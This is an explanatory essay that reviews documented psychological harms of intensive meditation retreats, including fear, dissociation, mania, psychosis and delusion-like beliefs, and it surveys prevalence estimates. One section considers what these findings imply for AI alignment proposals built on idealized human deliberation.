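# Adverse effects of intensive meditation retreats as evidence about prolonged introspection

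## What happens on an intensive meditation retreat, and what could it show about prolonged introspection?

An intensive meditation retreat is a residential stay of several days to several months during which people meditate for many hours a day, usually in silence. People attend for many reasons, from stress to religious conviction, and many are glad they went. Some, however, become anxious, feel detached from themselves or lose touch with reality during the retreat, and some return with a lasting change in their sense of who they are or what matters to them. These outcomes are studied by psychologists and psychiatrists mainly for safety reasons, but are also imperfect evidence about the effects of prolonged introspection.

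### The ten-day course and longer retreats

The retreat a newcomer is most likely to encounter is a ten-day silent course in insight meditation (*vipassana*), a Buddhist practice of observing sensations, thoughts and feelings as they arise and pass. Many centres around the world follow the format of S. N. Goenka, a Burmese-born teacher. Dhamma Patapa's *Introduction to the Technique*, the rulebook of one such centre, gives the timetable. A bell rings at 4:00 in the morning. Students meditate from 4:30 to 6:30, have breakfast, and meditate again from 8:00 until lunch at 11:00. The afternoon session runs from 1:00 to 5:00. After a tea break, students meditate for another hour, hear a talk of an hour and a quarter, and meditate for a final 45 minutes. Lights go out at 9:30. This schedule includes ten and three-quarter hours of meditation a day and leaves at most six and a half hours for sleep.

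Lunch is the last full meal. At five o'clock new students have fruit and tea with milk, while returning students have only lemon water or tea without milk. Students keep silent from the start of the course until the morning of the last full day, and may not communicate by gestures or written notes either. They hand in their phones and commit to staying until the end. They may not read, write, listen to music, pray, touch one another or exercise beyond walking. They may speak to the management, and they may see the teacher privately between noon and one o'clock or ask a question in the hall in the evening. Dhamma Patapa reserves those times with the teacher for questions about the technique and the talks, so a student in distress has little time to talk about it. The centre also warns applicants that old psychiatric symptoms may come back during or after a course, and advises people with significant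 mental health issues against attending.

Other short retreats are harsher or milder than this, and their reported hours can be misleading. *Meditation-Induced Psychosis* (Joshi, Manandhar and Sharma, 2021) describes a twenty-day vipassana programme with about 18 hours of meditation, one meal, and four to five hours of sleep a day. These figures may be rough because they come from a patient's clinical history, not a published timetable. The seven-day Zen retreat in *Effects of a 7-Day Meditation Retreat on the Brain Function* filled almost 12 hours a day, but that included yoga, cleaning and reading texts. Participants sat in meditation for a little under five hours a day, in blocks of about half an hour with slow walking in between.

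Retreats of one to three months do not usually involve more hours of meditation a day than shorter ones. Conklin, Zanesco and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in peripheral oxytocin and vasopressin*, studied two insight retreats, each a month long, at Spirit Rock, a centre in California. Each day, participants meditated for about ten hours, alternating between sitting and walking every 30 to 45 minutes, and did an hour of kitchen or housekeeping work. They avoided talking and eye contact except in regular meetings with teachers. Spirit Rock accepted only applicants who had already attended at least two retreats of a week or longer.

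The best-known three-month retreat in the West takes place each autumn at the Insight Meditation Society (IMS) in Barre, Massachusetts. A typical day there runs from 5:30 in the morning to 10:00 at night and includes three meals and a period of service, according to IMS's *FAQs About Retreats*. IMS's *Three-Month, Part 1 & Part 2* (2022) states that full silence starts only on the third evening and that participants talk again in the last few days as they prepare to go home. During the silence, each participant meets with one of two assigned teachers every two or three days. In a letter to participants, the IMS teachers call intensive practice "powerful (and, at times, stressful)" and ask each person to answer a questionnaire about their background honestly before the retreat begins.

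Joseph Goldstein, one of the founders, says in IMS's *A Unique Offering with a Long Tradition* (2023) that the length of the retreat itself matters. One year it ran for only two months instead of three, and all the teachers noticed the difference, because practice tends to deepen markedly in the third month. This is the impression of experienced teachers who believe in long retreats, and nobody measured anything. If they are right, ten-day and three-month retreats may differ in kind, and findings from one may not apply to the other.

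Participants also differ between retreats. *Shifting Baselines* (Skwara, King and colleagues, 2022) describes the Shamatha Project, a research programme built around two three-month retreats in Colorado. Its participants had already meditated for about 2,600 hours on average, and a clinical psychologist had interviewed them to screen for psychiatric disorders. They practised for six to eight hours a day and met their teacher one-to-one once a week. About five and a half of those daily hours were solitary practice, according to *Intensive training induces longitudinal changes in meditation state-related EEG oscillatory activity*. Someone on a first ten-day course may therefore meditate for longer each day than these participants did, with far less preparation.

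### Concentration practice and insight practice

In concentration practice the meditator keeps attention on a single object, usually the breath, felt at the nostrils or in the rise and fall of the belly, though an image or even a thought will serve. Lutz, Slagter and colleagues (2008), in *Attention regulation and monitoring in meditation*, call this focused attention. The mind soon wanders, and most of the practice consists of bringing it back. *Attentional and cognitive monitoring brain networks in long-term meditators* describes the steps: the meditator monitors where attention is, detects that it has strayed, disengages it from the distraction, and directs it back to the object. This may happen hundreds of times in a day. The meditator responds in the same way whether the distraction is a worry about money or an itch. One of the practitioners whose interviews contributed to *PROMISE*,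 a psychological model of mindfulness meditation, described the resulting state as a mind "sharp like a pencil".

In insight practice, the meditator stops focusing on a single object and watches whatever comes up, such as a sound, a pain in the knee or a flash of irritation. Psychologists call this open monitoring. If she remembers a quarrel with her sister, she notices that a memory has come, that her jaw is tight and that anger is present, and she watches each of these shift and fade instead of going back over who was right. According to *PROMISE*, she also actively lets go of expectations, judgments and opinions, as people do in concentration practice. Over time she may come to see her thoughts as passing events and not as truths about herself. Vieten, Wahbeh and colleagues (2018) discuss this change as "decentering" in *Future directions in meditation research*. On Goenka's courses, students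 also arrive knowing what they are supposed to find, because Dhamma Patapa tells them in advance that they will experience impermanence, suffering and the absence of a permanent self.

Most retreats combine the two kinds of practice. Goenka's students begin with the breath, to sharpen attention, and then turn to the body and mind at large. Goldstein says that strong concentration lets people enter the "Progress of Insight", a sequence of stages that the Burmese tradition of Mahasi Sayadaw describes in detail. The two kinds also overlap. *Consciousness, mindfulness, and introspection* classes one technique with concentration training even though its object of attention is the "space of the mind" and anything that occurs in it.

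Neither practice involves working something out, and observing thoughts may be a very different activity from reasoning with them. Some Buddhist retreats do include reasoning. *Report from a Tibetan Monastery* compares concentrative meditation with an analytical kind, and *Mindfulness-based interventions* describes a thirty-day course at Kopan Monastery in Kathmandu with three hours of meditation, four of teaching and one and a half of group discussion each day. Participants there are silent only from dinner until after lunch the next day.

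### The clinical terms

*Introspection* is attention directed at one's own mental states, whether to observe them or to reason about them. A man who asks himself why he keeps avoiding an old friend is introspecting, and so is a meditator who notices fear as a tightness in the chest. *Rumination* is repetitive, hard-to-stop thinking about oneself and one's distress, such as lying awake replaying a humiliating remark. Meditation teachers aim to train introspection and interrupt rumination. *Internally directed cognition and mindfulness* gives a theoretical reason to expect that they succeed, because in both kinds of practice attention stays on the present moment, which may keep rumination from starting. But this reasoning applies only to people who manage to follow the instructions, and a beginner with ten hours a day to fill and nothing to read may ruminate instead.

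*Dissociation* is a disruption of the usual unity of awareness, memory, body and self. A woman might find herself at the far end of the garden with no memory of walking there, or look at her hand and not feel that it is hers. *Depersonalization* is the feeling of being detached from oneself, as when a man eats his breakfast and seems to be watching somebody else eat it. In *derealization* the world feels unreal, so the dining hall might seem like a stage set. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* (Baer, Crane and colleagues, 2019) cites meditators who felt "unreal, disoriented, or alienated", which partly fits all three. Decentering also involves stepping back from one's own thoughts, and a description alone may not distinguish it from depersonalization. It helps to know whether the person can end the detachment at will.

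People with depersonalization generally know that the strangeness is a feeling, but people with *psychosis* lose that knowledge. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, with hallucinations, delusions or disordered thought. Someone who hears voices from an empty room is hallucinating, and someone who remains certain, despite all reassurance, that his family has poisoned his dinner has a delusion. Researchers who work from interviews or questionnaires often cannot make a diagnosis, so some use the more cautious term *delusion-like ideation* for beliefs that resemble delusions but that no clinician has necessarily diagnosed. An example would be a retreatant's growing conviction that the evening talks contain messages for her alone.

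An *adverse effect* is an unwanted, harmful experience that, in the assessor's judgment, meditation caused. A panic attack on the fourth day of a retreat is an adverse effect only if there is good reason to think that the person would not have had it at home. In *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026) reserve the phrase "adverse experience" for anything distressing that occurs in the context of meditation. They object that many earlier studies relied on participants' own opinions about the cause to classify such experiences as effects. Baer and colleagues also consider severity, using a scale from psychotherapy research that runs from events without consequences, through distress, to events that need countermeasures, leave lasting damage, or put the person in hospital or in danger of death.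 They do not consider mild and moderate events to be harm, so an hour of grief during meditation would not count.

*Functional impairment* is a reduced ability to work, care for oneself or keep up relationships. For example, a teacher is impaired if she can't follow a conversation or stand in front of a class for two weeks after a retreat, but not if she feels odd and teaches as usual. Beloborodova and colleagues measured impairment by asking people how far their difficult meditation experiences had "impaired my ability to function", from not at all to severely, and how long the impairment had lasted, from a day or less to more than a month. These are self-reports, but an employer or spouse could confirm the impairment.

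### From meditators to an idealized reasoner

Some proposals for aligning artificial intelligence with human judgment would have an AI system defer to what a person would conclude after very long thought under good conditions. In one proposal, HCH, the person consults hypothetical copies of himself. Philosophers and AI researchers describe various processes of this sort. Here, *idealized deliberation* means any hypothetical process in which a person thinks under better conditions than real life offers and others then treat the conclusion as authoritative. If such long thought can unsettle the thinker, the system might end up deferring to an unsettled mind. The adverse effects of intensive meditation retreats may be evidence about this risk.

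1. Intensive retreats are the closest common case of long, uninterrupted inward attention.
2. Intensive retreats destabilize some people.
3. An idealized reasoner would also attend inwardly for long stretches.
4. So an idealized reasoner may be destabilized, and its conclusions with it.

Retreats are arguably the closest common case of prolonged, uninterrupted introspection. Conklin and colleagues point out that most studies of meditation concern single sessions or programmes of six to eight weeks with rather little practice, and that people on retreat can practise far more than daily life normally permits. Prisoners in solitary confinement are isolated, but nobody has taught or asked them to look inward. Patients in psychoanalysis look inward for years, but only for an hour at a time and in conversation. Even retreats are uninterrupted only by comparison, since participants stop to eat,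 sleep, wash dishes and listen to talks. Retreats also involve silence, early rising and, in some places, very little food, any of which might cause some of the harm.

Adverse experiences support the claim that retreats destabilize some people only if the retreats caused them, which makes them adverse effects in the strict sense. The claim doesn't require many such effects, and even a small risk per person could matter a great deal if one person's conclusions were to carry authority over everyone else.

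Whether an idealized reasoner would introspect at all depends on the question it is considering. Someone who spends a subjective century designing bridges thinks for a long time, but hardly about himself. The worry is stronger when the question is what the reasoner values, or would value on reflection, because the reasoner's own mind is then a large part of the subject.

Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion does not follow. The argument is an analogy, and it depends on the assumption that whatever unsettles meditators would also be present in the idealized case. It also combines two claims, that prolonged introspection can destabilize people and that it can lead them to bad conclusions, and either could be true without the other. People in considerable distress can still reason well about many things, and someone may come out of months of silence calm and rested but quite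 sure of something false.

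## What harms have been documented?

Much of what researchers know about the range of harms comes from the Varieties of Contemplative Experience project, which Willoughby Britton, a clinical psychologist, and Jared Lindahl, a scholar of religion, ran at Brown University. *The varieties of contemplative experience* (Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) describes the project's main study. Between 2010 and 2016, the team interviewed 60 Western Buddhist meditators about their own experiences and 32 experts, mostly meditation teachers, about what they had seen in students or patients. Eleven people gave both kinds of interview.

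### The interview study

The team deliberately looked for difficult cases. They first approached experienced teachers at well-respected centres, who gave the study's contact details to students who had had notable or difficult experiences. Many of those students passed the details on to fellow meditators. To qualify, a meditator had to report something challenging, or a significant psychological or bodily change. The team interviewed 73 people and excluded 13, including four who reported no difficulties and four whose difficulties had another sufficient explanation. The remaining 60 came in equal numbers from the Theravāda, Zen and Tibetan traditions. Most were experienced meditators; 60% taught meditation and 43% had practised for more than 10,000 hours.

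The study provides a lot of information about the difficulties meditators can have, but it cannot show how often they occur. It admitted only people who had experienced difficulties, and nobody knows how many meditators its 60 participants were drawn from.

Interviews lasted from 45 minutes to two hours. The interviewers asked open questions, such as whether the person had experienced anything significant that was unexpected or difficult, and asked for plain descriptions instead of Buddhist terms. Coders then gave each transcript passage a working label. Pairs of coders reviewed the first 30 interviews, settled their disagreements, and tried the revised labels on the other 30. They ended with 59 categories of experience in seven domains. On a sample of transcripts that two people coded, agreement was 0.70 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect.

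| Domain | Meditators reporting it | Some of its categories |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 100% | Fear, anxiety, panic or paranoia (82%); positive emotion (75%); depression or grief (57%); traumatic memories (43%) |
| Thinking | 93% | Changed worldview (48%); delusional, irrational or paranormal beliefs (47%) |
| Social life | 90% | Impaired relationships (50%); impairment at work (42%) |
| Body | 88% | Energy-like sensations (63%); changes in sleep (62%) |
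| Motivation | 82% | Changed motivation or goals (78%); loss of pleasure or drive (18%) |
| Perception | 78% | Hallucinations, visions or illusions (42%); seeing lights (33%) |
| Sense of self | 75% | Blurred boundaries with other people or the world (53%); loss of the sense of being the one who acts (25%) |

These percentages count only what people brought up themselves, so the true figures within the group are probably higher. They also include experiences that weren't necessarily harmful, such as bliss, which was counted as a positive emotion. Reactions to some experiences varied from person to person. When the boundary between self and world dissolved, for example, people responded with anything from curiosity to joy to terror. Lindahl and colleagues conclude that very few of the 59 categories of experience were bad for everyone who had them.

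Still, the median duration of these people's symptoms was between one and three years, and some had symptoms for more than a decade. Almost three-quarters reported moderate or severe impairment in at least one part of life. Impairment counted as moderate if the person temporarily lost a quarter to a half of their usual functioning or needed outpatient treatment, and as severe if the loss was greater or persistent, or if they needed a hospital stay. Seventeen per cent had needed inpatient treatment, and 17% reported suicidality.

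For 72% of the group, difficulties began during a retreat or straight after one, and 41% were meditating for ten or more hours a day at the time. But a quarter were meditating for an hour or less a day, and 12% had difficulties within their first ten days of practice. This suggests that difficulties aren't limited to long retreats, though the study can't show how much riskier those retreats are.

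Lindahl and colleagues judged whether meditation had played a part using criteria borrowed from regulators, who apply them to suspected side effects of treatments. They asked meditators six questions: whether they blamed meditation, whether the problem started during practice or soon after, whether practice worsened symptoms they already had, whether the problem happened more than once, whether it eased when they practised less, and whether it returned when they practised again. Two yeses made a case "possibly related", which was enough for inclusion, and the average was 4.2. The last two questions are the most informative, and about 60% said yes to each. But these answers rely on memory, in some cases of events many years earlier, and people who cut back on meditation often leave a retreat at the same time, so they also get more sleep and company. The researchers regard the results as a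 reason to investigate further, and say that settling the matter would take randomized trials that follow people for several years.

### Fear, traumatic memories and dissociation

Meditators reported fear more often than anything else. It was often a reaction to some other change, such as no longer feeling in control of one's own movements, but sometimes it had no object. *I was trying to save the world* (Solomonova, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of interviews from the same project, quotes a meditator for whom every sound in a Zen meditation hall meant that something bad was about to happen. "I've never been that scared in my life," this person said. Another began to think during the last hour of meditation before bed that someone was in the room, and then, after a second wave of fear, "really just freaked out". The paper classes both experiences as paranoia. Panic is evidently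 hard to distinguish from a false belief about danger, even for researchers with access to the whole interview.

Traumatic memories returned for 43% of the meditators, and 47% of the experts had seen this in students or patients. People with a history of trauma were most at risk, but emotionally charged material also came up for others. Meditators often felt tension in the body release during practice, sometimes with a pleasant surge of energy and sometimes with a traumatic memory. Someone who had avoided thinking about an assault for years might remember it this way in a silent hall, with several hours of sitting still ahead. Guidelines for clinical mindfulness programmes now list traumatic flashbacks among the risks to participants.

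One of the clearest descriptions of dissociation concerns a man who had not been on a retreat. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Meditation as a Therapy or a Threat*, describe seven patients whom psychiatrists in India saw after periods of meditation. One was a man of 21 who had started meditating at weekends with YouTube videos. After every session he felt outside his body, which seemed lifeless to him. His surroundings lost their colour and looked artificial, like a stage on which people were acting out roles. These experiences, known as depersonalization and derealization, frightened him and impaired his functioning. His doctors told him to stop meditating and prescribed an antidepressant and a sedative. The episodes stopped within a week and had not come back months later. Because he stopped meditating and started the drugs at the same time, it is unclear which helped. The timing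 of the episodes is better evidence that meditation caused them, since they followed every session and he had no other new stress in his life.

### Mania and psychosis

Mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy in which people sleep little, talk fast and often overestimate what they can do. Singh and colleagues describe a 43-year-old shopkeeper who became manic after a ten-day residential course with 11 hours of meditation a day. When he came home, his family noticed that he talked without pause, stayed up all night and approached strangers in parks. He had had one manic episode three years earlier, had been stable on medication since, and kept taking it during the course. Doctors admitted him, raised his dose and added other drugs, and he improved in ten days. Staying on medication did not prevent his relapse, but he might have relapsed that month even without the course.

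Another patient, a 26-year-old student, had no psychiatric history. She had been going to a meditation centre for four months and had begun to meditate for hours at any time of day, without guidance and on too little sleep. She came to believe that the "vibes" from meditation enabled her to do anything.

Psychosis appears less often in these reports than fear, but it is described much better because it brings people to hospital. *Psychosis Triggered by Intensive Meditation* (Galvao de Oliveira, 2025) describes a 31-year-old woman in London who attended a seven-day retreat with long periods of sitting and little social contact. After three days, she began to see people's faces turn demonic. She heard voices and became convinced that she and her family were in grave danger and that only her own death could save them. She left the retreat early and went into a psychiatric unit, where a low dose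 of the antipsychotic olanzapine cleared her symptoms within six days.

She had also had a drug-induced psychosis six years earlier. Galvao de Oliveira calls her "previously healthy" and argues that the stress of meditation was the main trigger, because she had gone six years without symptoms and tested negative for drugs. The test makes a relapse into drug use unlikely, but it doesn't show whether she was unusually susceptible to psychosis, and her history suggests that she was. The retreat probably set off an episode in a vulnerable person, so her case doesn't show what a similar retreat would do to someone else.

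Joshi and colleagues describe a man in Nepal who became psychotic on two retreats nine years apart. After his first intensive course, a ten-day retreat, he heard voices and believed that people were persecuting him. He recovered within a month on medication, then stayed well without it for nine years. Thinking that no harm could come after so long, he joined a twenty-day vipassana programme. On the sixteenth day he began saying that people were watching him and meant to hurt him, and two days later the centre sent him home. There he accused his wife of an affair with his brother, threw away food that he believed she had poisoned, and attacked her. He returned to normal after ten days in hospital.

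Meditation preceded the same illness twice, and the man was healthy in between, which makes this case closer to an experiment than most. Even so, Joshi and colleagues rate the link with meditation as only "possible" on a standard scale for drug reactions. He was also short of sleep and food on the second retreat, and his first episode may have been a sign that he was prone to others.

Another of the seven Indian patients was a 38-year-old widow who had moved into an ashram, a religious community, a month earlier. After a week of intense meditation, she told people that her organs had stopped working and that she was dead. She had stopped eating because she believed the dead don't need food. Relatives took her to hospital after she fainted with low blood sugar. She improved within a week on antipsychotic medication. A year later, she was no longer taking any medication and had not relapsed.

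Case reports are good evidence that some people become manic or psychotic during or just after intensive meditation, including people with no known psychiatric history. Many recover quickly with treatment. A careful report also establishes the order of events, which a questionnaire completed years later may not. But case reports can't show how common these episodes are, because psychiatrists write up the striking cases that reach them and nobody counts the people who attended the same retreats and stayed well. They also can't show whether a patient would have become ill with normal sleep and meals. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that lost sleep, fasting and sensory deprivation might account for the symptoms, and that they heard only from patients and relatives, not from the meditation teachers.

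The order of events can also mislead. One of Singh and colleagues' patients, a 30-year-old bank employee, joined a meditation centre, gave up her job and home after a few months to live there, and over two years slowly developed what her doctors diagnosed as schizophrenia. She began meditating before she was diagnosed, but the decision to give up her job and home might itself have been an early symptom. Solomonova and colleagues discuss a parallel in "Jerusalem syndrome", a brief religious psychosis in visitors to the city. Some visitors seem to have travelled there because they were already delusional, while others had shown no sign of illness before they arrived. Singh and colleagues also write that their psychotic patients had attended intensive retreats, but one was a medical student who meditated on his own, building up from ten minutes to two hours a day.

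### A mission to save the world

The coders in the interview study had the most trouble with the category "delusional, irrational, or paranormal beliefs". Solomonova and colleagues re-examined it after adding eight meditators from the Goenka tradition to the original 60, and one more expert. They found delusion-like ideation in 33 of the 68 meditators. The category is deliberately wide. It includes both beliefs that the meditators themselves later called delusional and experiences such as contact with a disembodied teacher, which many Buddhists would regard as possible or even desirable. The figure therefore doesn't mean that half the sample had delusions, and the sample was made up of people with difficulties.

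The beliefs of the 33 people fell into eight types. Thirteen people thought they had acquired special knowledge, such as a sense of what was happening to friends elsewhere. Nine had ideas about death or dying, including one who was convinced that his teacher was dying, ran to the teacher's house and woke him up. Eight believed that particular people meant to harm them, and seven had a more general paranoia. Seven were grandiose, believing they had an extraordinary role or ability. Five felt that an outside force was controlling them, and five found personal messages in ordinary events, such as a number they took as a sign of coming enlightenment. Two mistook other people's identities. Half of the 33 had more than one type of belief, and one person had six.

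The types overlapped in the person whose words gave the study its title. This meditator thought they had uncovered a "black Tantric plot" and was trying to save the world from it. The teacher and the head of the centre seemed to be involved, so the meditator threw water in the teacher's face, lightly slapped the head of the centre and jumped out of a car to escape. Grandiosity and fear of others occurred together in four people, more often than any other pair, perhaps because someone who believes they have such a large mission might also expect enemies.

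The case of a young American who was well and had no history of trauma shows how such a belief can develop. At 23 he was on his fourth ten-day Goenka course and working much harder than before. Around the eighth day he had visions of sacrificing himself to save mankind. At first he thought they were "kind of crazy", but then he could no longer see them as mere images. When Goenka mentioned a tree in a recorded talk, he took it as an instruction to sit under one and suffer as the Buddha had. He decided that the retreat was a test which students passed by realising it was staged, and he went into the hall and announced "I am!", believing this was the password. A teacher suggested hospital and had an assistant drive him there, but the assistant let him decide whether to go in. He concluded that this was another part of the test and stayed outside. He then returned to the retreat. When it ended,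 the centre let him drive other students home, and they asked to get out of the car during the journey.

His parents found him sitting under a tree. He saw therapists for some months but took no medication, and the messages faded over half a year. In his account, he kept taking evidence against his theory as evidence for it, and the people around him gave him more to interpret by leaving decisions to him.

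The other long case histories vary. In one, a 32-year-old woman from Eastern Europe, with no psychiatric diagnosis but a history of sexual abuse, went on a ten-day Tibetan Buddhist retreat as a beginner. She had no thoughts for about three days, then became afraid of dying and suspected that the teacher had a special message for her. When she asked him whether she was going crazy, he told her to keep meditating. On the way home the road signs seemed to address her, and she soon needed hospital treatment. Three weeks later she felt compelled to meditate again, and after about three days she became psychotic again and believed the people around her were demons. She and her psychologist both blamed the retreat rather than her childhood. The relapse suggests that meditation played a part, although she may not have fully recovered from the first psychosis after only three weeks.

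A Zen student with bipolar disorder, who had stopped taking lithium, believed that his teacher had chosen him as successor and roared like a lion at a nun who asked him to stand up. The monastery sent him away, and he did not contact it again for 25 years. Looking back, he still couldn't say whether some of his experiences had been illness or real insight. Another man, who had no psychiatric diagnosis, came to believe that an "energy" in his body was a guide with a will of its own. He once followed it almost into a fatal accident, pulling back at the last moment. He never saw a psychiatrist, became a spiritual teacher, and believes the energy opened his heart.

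For six of the 33, the ideas stayed within the setting of meditation and needed no psychiatric treatment. In one of the milder examples, a person on retreat was sure they had had a wonderful insight into exactly what to do about a job, but thought as soon as the retreat ended, "What was I thinking?" For the other 27, the ideas persisted outside formal practice, and in 22 cases they caused distress or disrupted the person's behaviour. Eight people left the retreat or had to leave. The study's results section gives nine people on antipsychotics, six with a psychiatric diagnosis and four in hospital, but its discussion section gives eleven, eight and five. Both sets of figures are probably too low, since they include only what people happened to mention. Sixteen people said they had continued to meditate, and three said they had stopped.

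Only seven of the 33 people came to see their experience as purely psychiatric. Fifteen had psychiatric care or a diagnosis but still thought the experience was at least partly religious, and eleven either never used a psychiatric explanation or rejected it. The severity of an episode did not determine which view people took, and some kept a religious interpretation of long and disabling episodes.

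People with delusion-like ideas were no more likely than the others in the sample to have a psychiatric or trauma history. This evidence is limited because the project had excluded anyone whose earlier condition could fully explain their experiences, and only three of the 68 had had bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Experience did not obviously protect against such ideas, since 14 of the 33 people with them had practiced regularly for over ten years, compared with 7 of the 35 without them.

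Of the 33 experts, ten had seen delusion-like ideas in students, and most of them considered this a reason to watch the student closely or step in. Three thought some of these ideas were normal. One Theravāda teacher said that certain statements about the self would sound like a real problem in a grocery store, but that on retreat "we do not see it that way". That view may often be wise, but it also means that people on a retreat can fail to notice when a student has stopped making sense.

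Interviews reach only people who survived. Solomonova and colleagues say that their sample does not include meditators who died, by suicide or otherwise, after such ideas, and they cite a 2021 *Harper's Magazine* article by the journalist David Kortava for reports of deaths. It is even harder to know what part meditation played in a suicide than in other cases, because the person cannot be asked. But leaving these deaths out of a list of harms will make the worst outcomes look milder than they are.

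### Old warnings about "meditation sickness"

Buddhist writers knew of these harms long before stressed Westerners took up monastic practices outside monasteries. In *"Meditation Sickness" in Medieval Chinese Buddhism and the Contemporary West*, Salguero (2023), a historian of Buddhism and medicine, discusses medieval Chinese works that name the mental and physical symptoms, explain them and recommend treatments. The earliest Chinese references date from about 454 CE, according to Faircloth's (2021) report on one of Salguero's talks. Salguero's 2026 sourcebook, *Meditation Sickness*, collects scriptures, historical documents and interviews with living practitioners from across the Buddhist world, with work by nearly thirty authors. *Don't Look Away*, Agsar's (2026) review of the book, quotes Salguero's statement that he is "in no way arguing that people should stop meditating".

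Salguero describes several of the texts in an article that NDTV republished. In a Pali discourse from the early centuries CE, the Buddha recalls headaches and other symptoms from concentrating too hard. *Secret Essentials for Curing Meditation Sickness*, a fifth-century scripture from Khotan, on the Silk Roads, describes skilled meditators who "went mad" when loud noises startled them. In the *Samyukta Agama*, a collection of early scriptures, a group of monks die by suicide after practising a meditation the Buddha had taught them, and he changes his instructions as a result.

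Other passages closely resemble accounts in the recent interviews. Solomonova and colleagues quote Düdjom Lingpa, a nineteenth-century Tibetan master, who lists passing experiences that concentration practice can bring on. One is paranoia about meeting people or going into town, which can grow into fury at the thought that everyone is gossiping about you. Another is the conviction that everything you see and hear, even the chirping of birds, is a sign meant for you. The woman who read messages in road signs on her way home from a Tibetan Buddhist retreat had much the same experience.

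These texts are not medical records. As Lindahl and colleagues warn, Buddhist accounts of the path often aim to instruct or to win an argument, and a story about monks who died may have served to explain why a rule changed. Modern reports may also resemble the old ones partly because Western Buddhists who study such writings describe their own experiences in the same terms. But the texts make it hard to argue that recent psychology invented the harms, or that they happen only to people who practise outside a tradition.

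Buddhist authors also worried about meditators who felt too good. The *Śūraṅgama Sūtra*, an eighth-century Chinese scripture, lists fifty "demonic states" that can arise when the mind is concentrated. In one, the meditator is so tormented that he longs for death. In another, he suddenly believes he has reached full realization, considers himself a saint and looks down even on the Buddhas. According to the scripture, the torment is harmless as long as the meditator knows where it comes from, but becomes dangerous if he mistakes it for holiness.

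## How common is harm, and how long does it last?

The most detailed recent figures concern American meditators in general, not people on retreat. Van Dam, Targett and colleagues (2025) surveyed 886 adults, from beginners to long-time meditators, in *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects*. Participants went through a checklist of 30 possible effects, such as feeling anxious or disembodied, and rated how intense each one had been, whether it was positive or negative, and whether it had disrupted their daily life (Association for Psychological Science, *Does Meditation Come With Side Effects?*).

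The results imply that out of every 1,000 such meditators, about 584 have had at least one adverse effect, 314 have had an experience they would call challenging, difficult or distressing, and 91 have been less able to function because of an adverse effect. These groups can overlap. Allowing only for sampling error, the true number whose functioning was impaired could be anywhere from about 70 to 110 per 1,000.

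Meditators who had been on a residential retreat were more likely than those who had not to report an effect that impaired their functioning. Retreat attendance was also associated with more adverse effects in a statistical model that included psychological distress, unusual beliefs and psychoticism (a tendency towards odd perceptions and thoughts). But the impairment need not have happened on a retreat, since someone could have attended one without trouble and become unwell years later while meditating at home. Retreat-goers have also probably meditated more than the other meditators, which gives them more opportunities to experience adverse effects.

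### Why published rates differ so much

Published estimates of how many meditators have side effects range from 1% to about two-thirds. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers count. For *Defining and measuring meditation-related adverse effects in mindfulness-based programs* (2021), Britton, Lindahl and colleagues interviewed 96 people who had taken an eight-week course in mindfulness-based cognitive therapy. *Childhood trauma and subclinical PTSD symptoms predict adverse effects and worse outcomes* reports that the rate in this group fell as the definition became stricter: 83% had at least one experience that was not a goal of the treatment, 58% had an unpleasant one, 37% had one with a negative impact on their lives, and between 6% and 14% had lasting bad effects. The 6% figure counts people whose functioning was impaired for more than a month, according to Brown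 University's *Making mindfulness meditation more helpful* (2021).

Reported rates also depend on how researchers ask. When Van Dam and colleagues asked a general question about challenging, difficult or distressing experiences, 31.4% of their participants said yes. On the 30-item checklist, 58.4% of the same people reported an adverse effect, and 78.3% ticked at least one item on another checklist, the Meditation-Related Adverse Effects Scale. Van Dam's explanation is that people often don't know whether an experience counts as adverse, so they don't mention it unless asked about it specifically.

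Checklists can also overcount adverse effects. Goldberg, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample*, used an 11-item version of the scale with 434 Americans who had tried meditation at least once. The items include anxiety, trouble sleeping, headaches and sensitive hearing, which have many causes, and participants had to judge for themselves whether meditation was responsible. The shortest duration they could choose was "a few days to 1 week", so someone who had felt anxious for an hour had to either overstate how long it lasted or report that it had never happened.

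Half of Goldberg and colleagues' sample reported at least one item on the checklist, compared with 78.3% of Van Dam and colleagues' later sample. The surveys' other results were much closer. In the earlier survey, 32.3% answered yes to a general question about difficult experiences and 10.6% reported some impairment, compared with 31.4% and 9.1% in the later one. This consistency makes the impairment figure more trustworthy than either checklist total, though both surveys relied on self-reports.

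Clinical trials produce the lowest rates, largely because few of them look for harm. Schlosser, Sparby and colleagues (2019) cite a review in *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators* in which only 1% of 4,031 participants in trials of mindfulness courses reported an adverse event. Only 36 of the 231 trials that might have provided data had protocols that mentioned adverse events. Many trials wait for participants to volunteer a complaint, and Jönhagen, Wood and colleagues (2024) warn in *Mindfulness Teacher Trainees’ Experiences (MTTE)* that this can understate the true frequency more than twentyfold.

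Most surveys ask whether people have *ever* had an adverse effect, and *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices* points out that such a lifetime figure can't give the risk of one programme. If every retreat carried an independent 2% risk of impairment, then after five retreats nearly 10% of participants would have been impaired at least once (1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096). A survey of these people would find a rate almost five times the risk of a single retreat.

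Studies of a single programme avoid this problem, but some participants drop out. Of the 315 people who completed a digital meditation course studied by Beloborodova and colleagues, 27.9% reported an adverse experience that they attributed to meditation. If every dropout had also had one, the rate would have been 35.3%. Dropouts could distort a retreat study more, since a participant who leaves in a panic on the fourth night is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire on the tenth day.

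Finally, rates depend on who takes part. Schlosser and colleagues advertised on social media and through Buddhist communities, meditation centres and mindfulness associations, and accepted only people who had meditated for at least two months and still did so at least once a week. This excluded anyone who had quit because of a bad experience, which would lower the reported rate. But people who have had a bad experience may be more willing to answer a survey about meditation, which would raise it. Nobody knows which bias is stronger.

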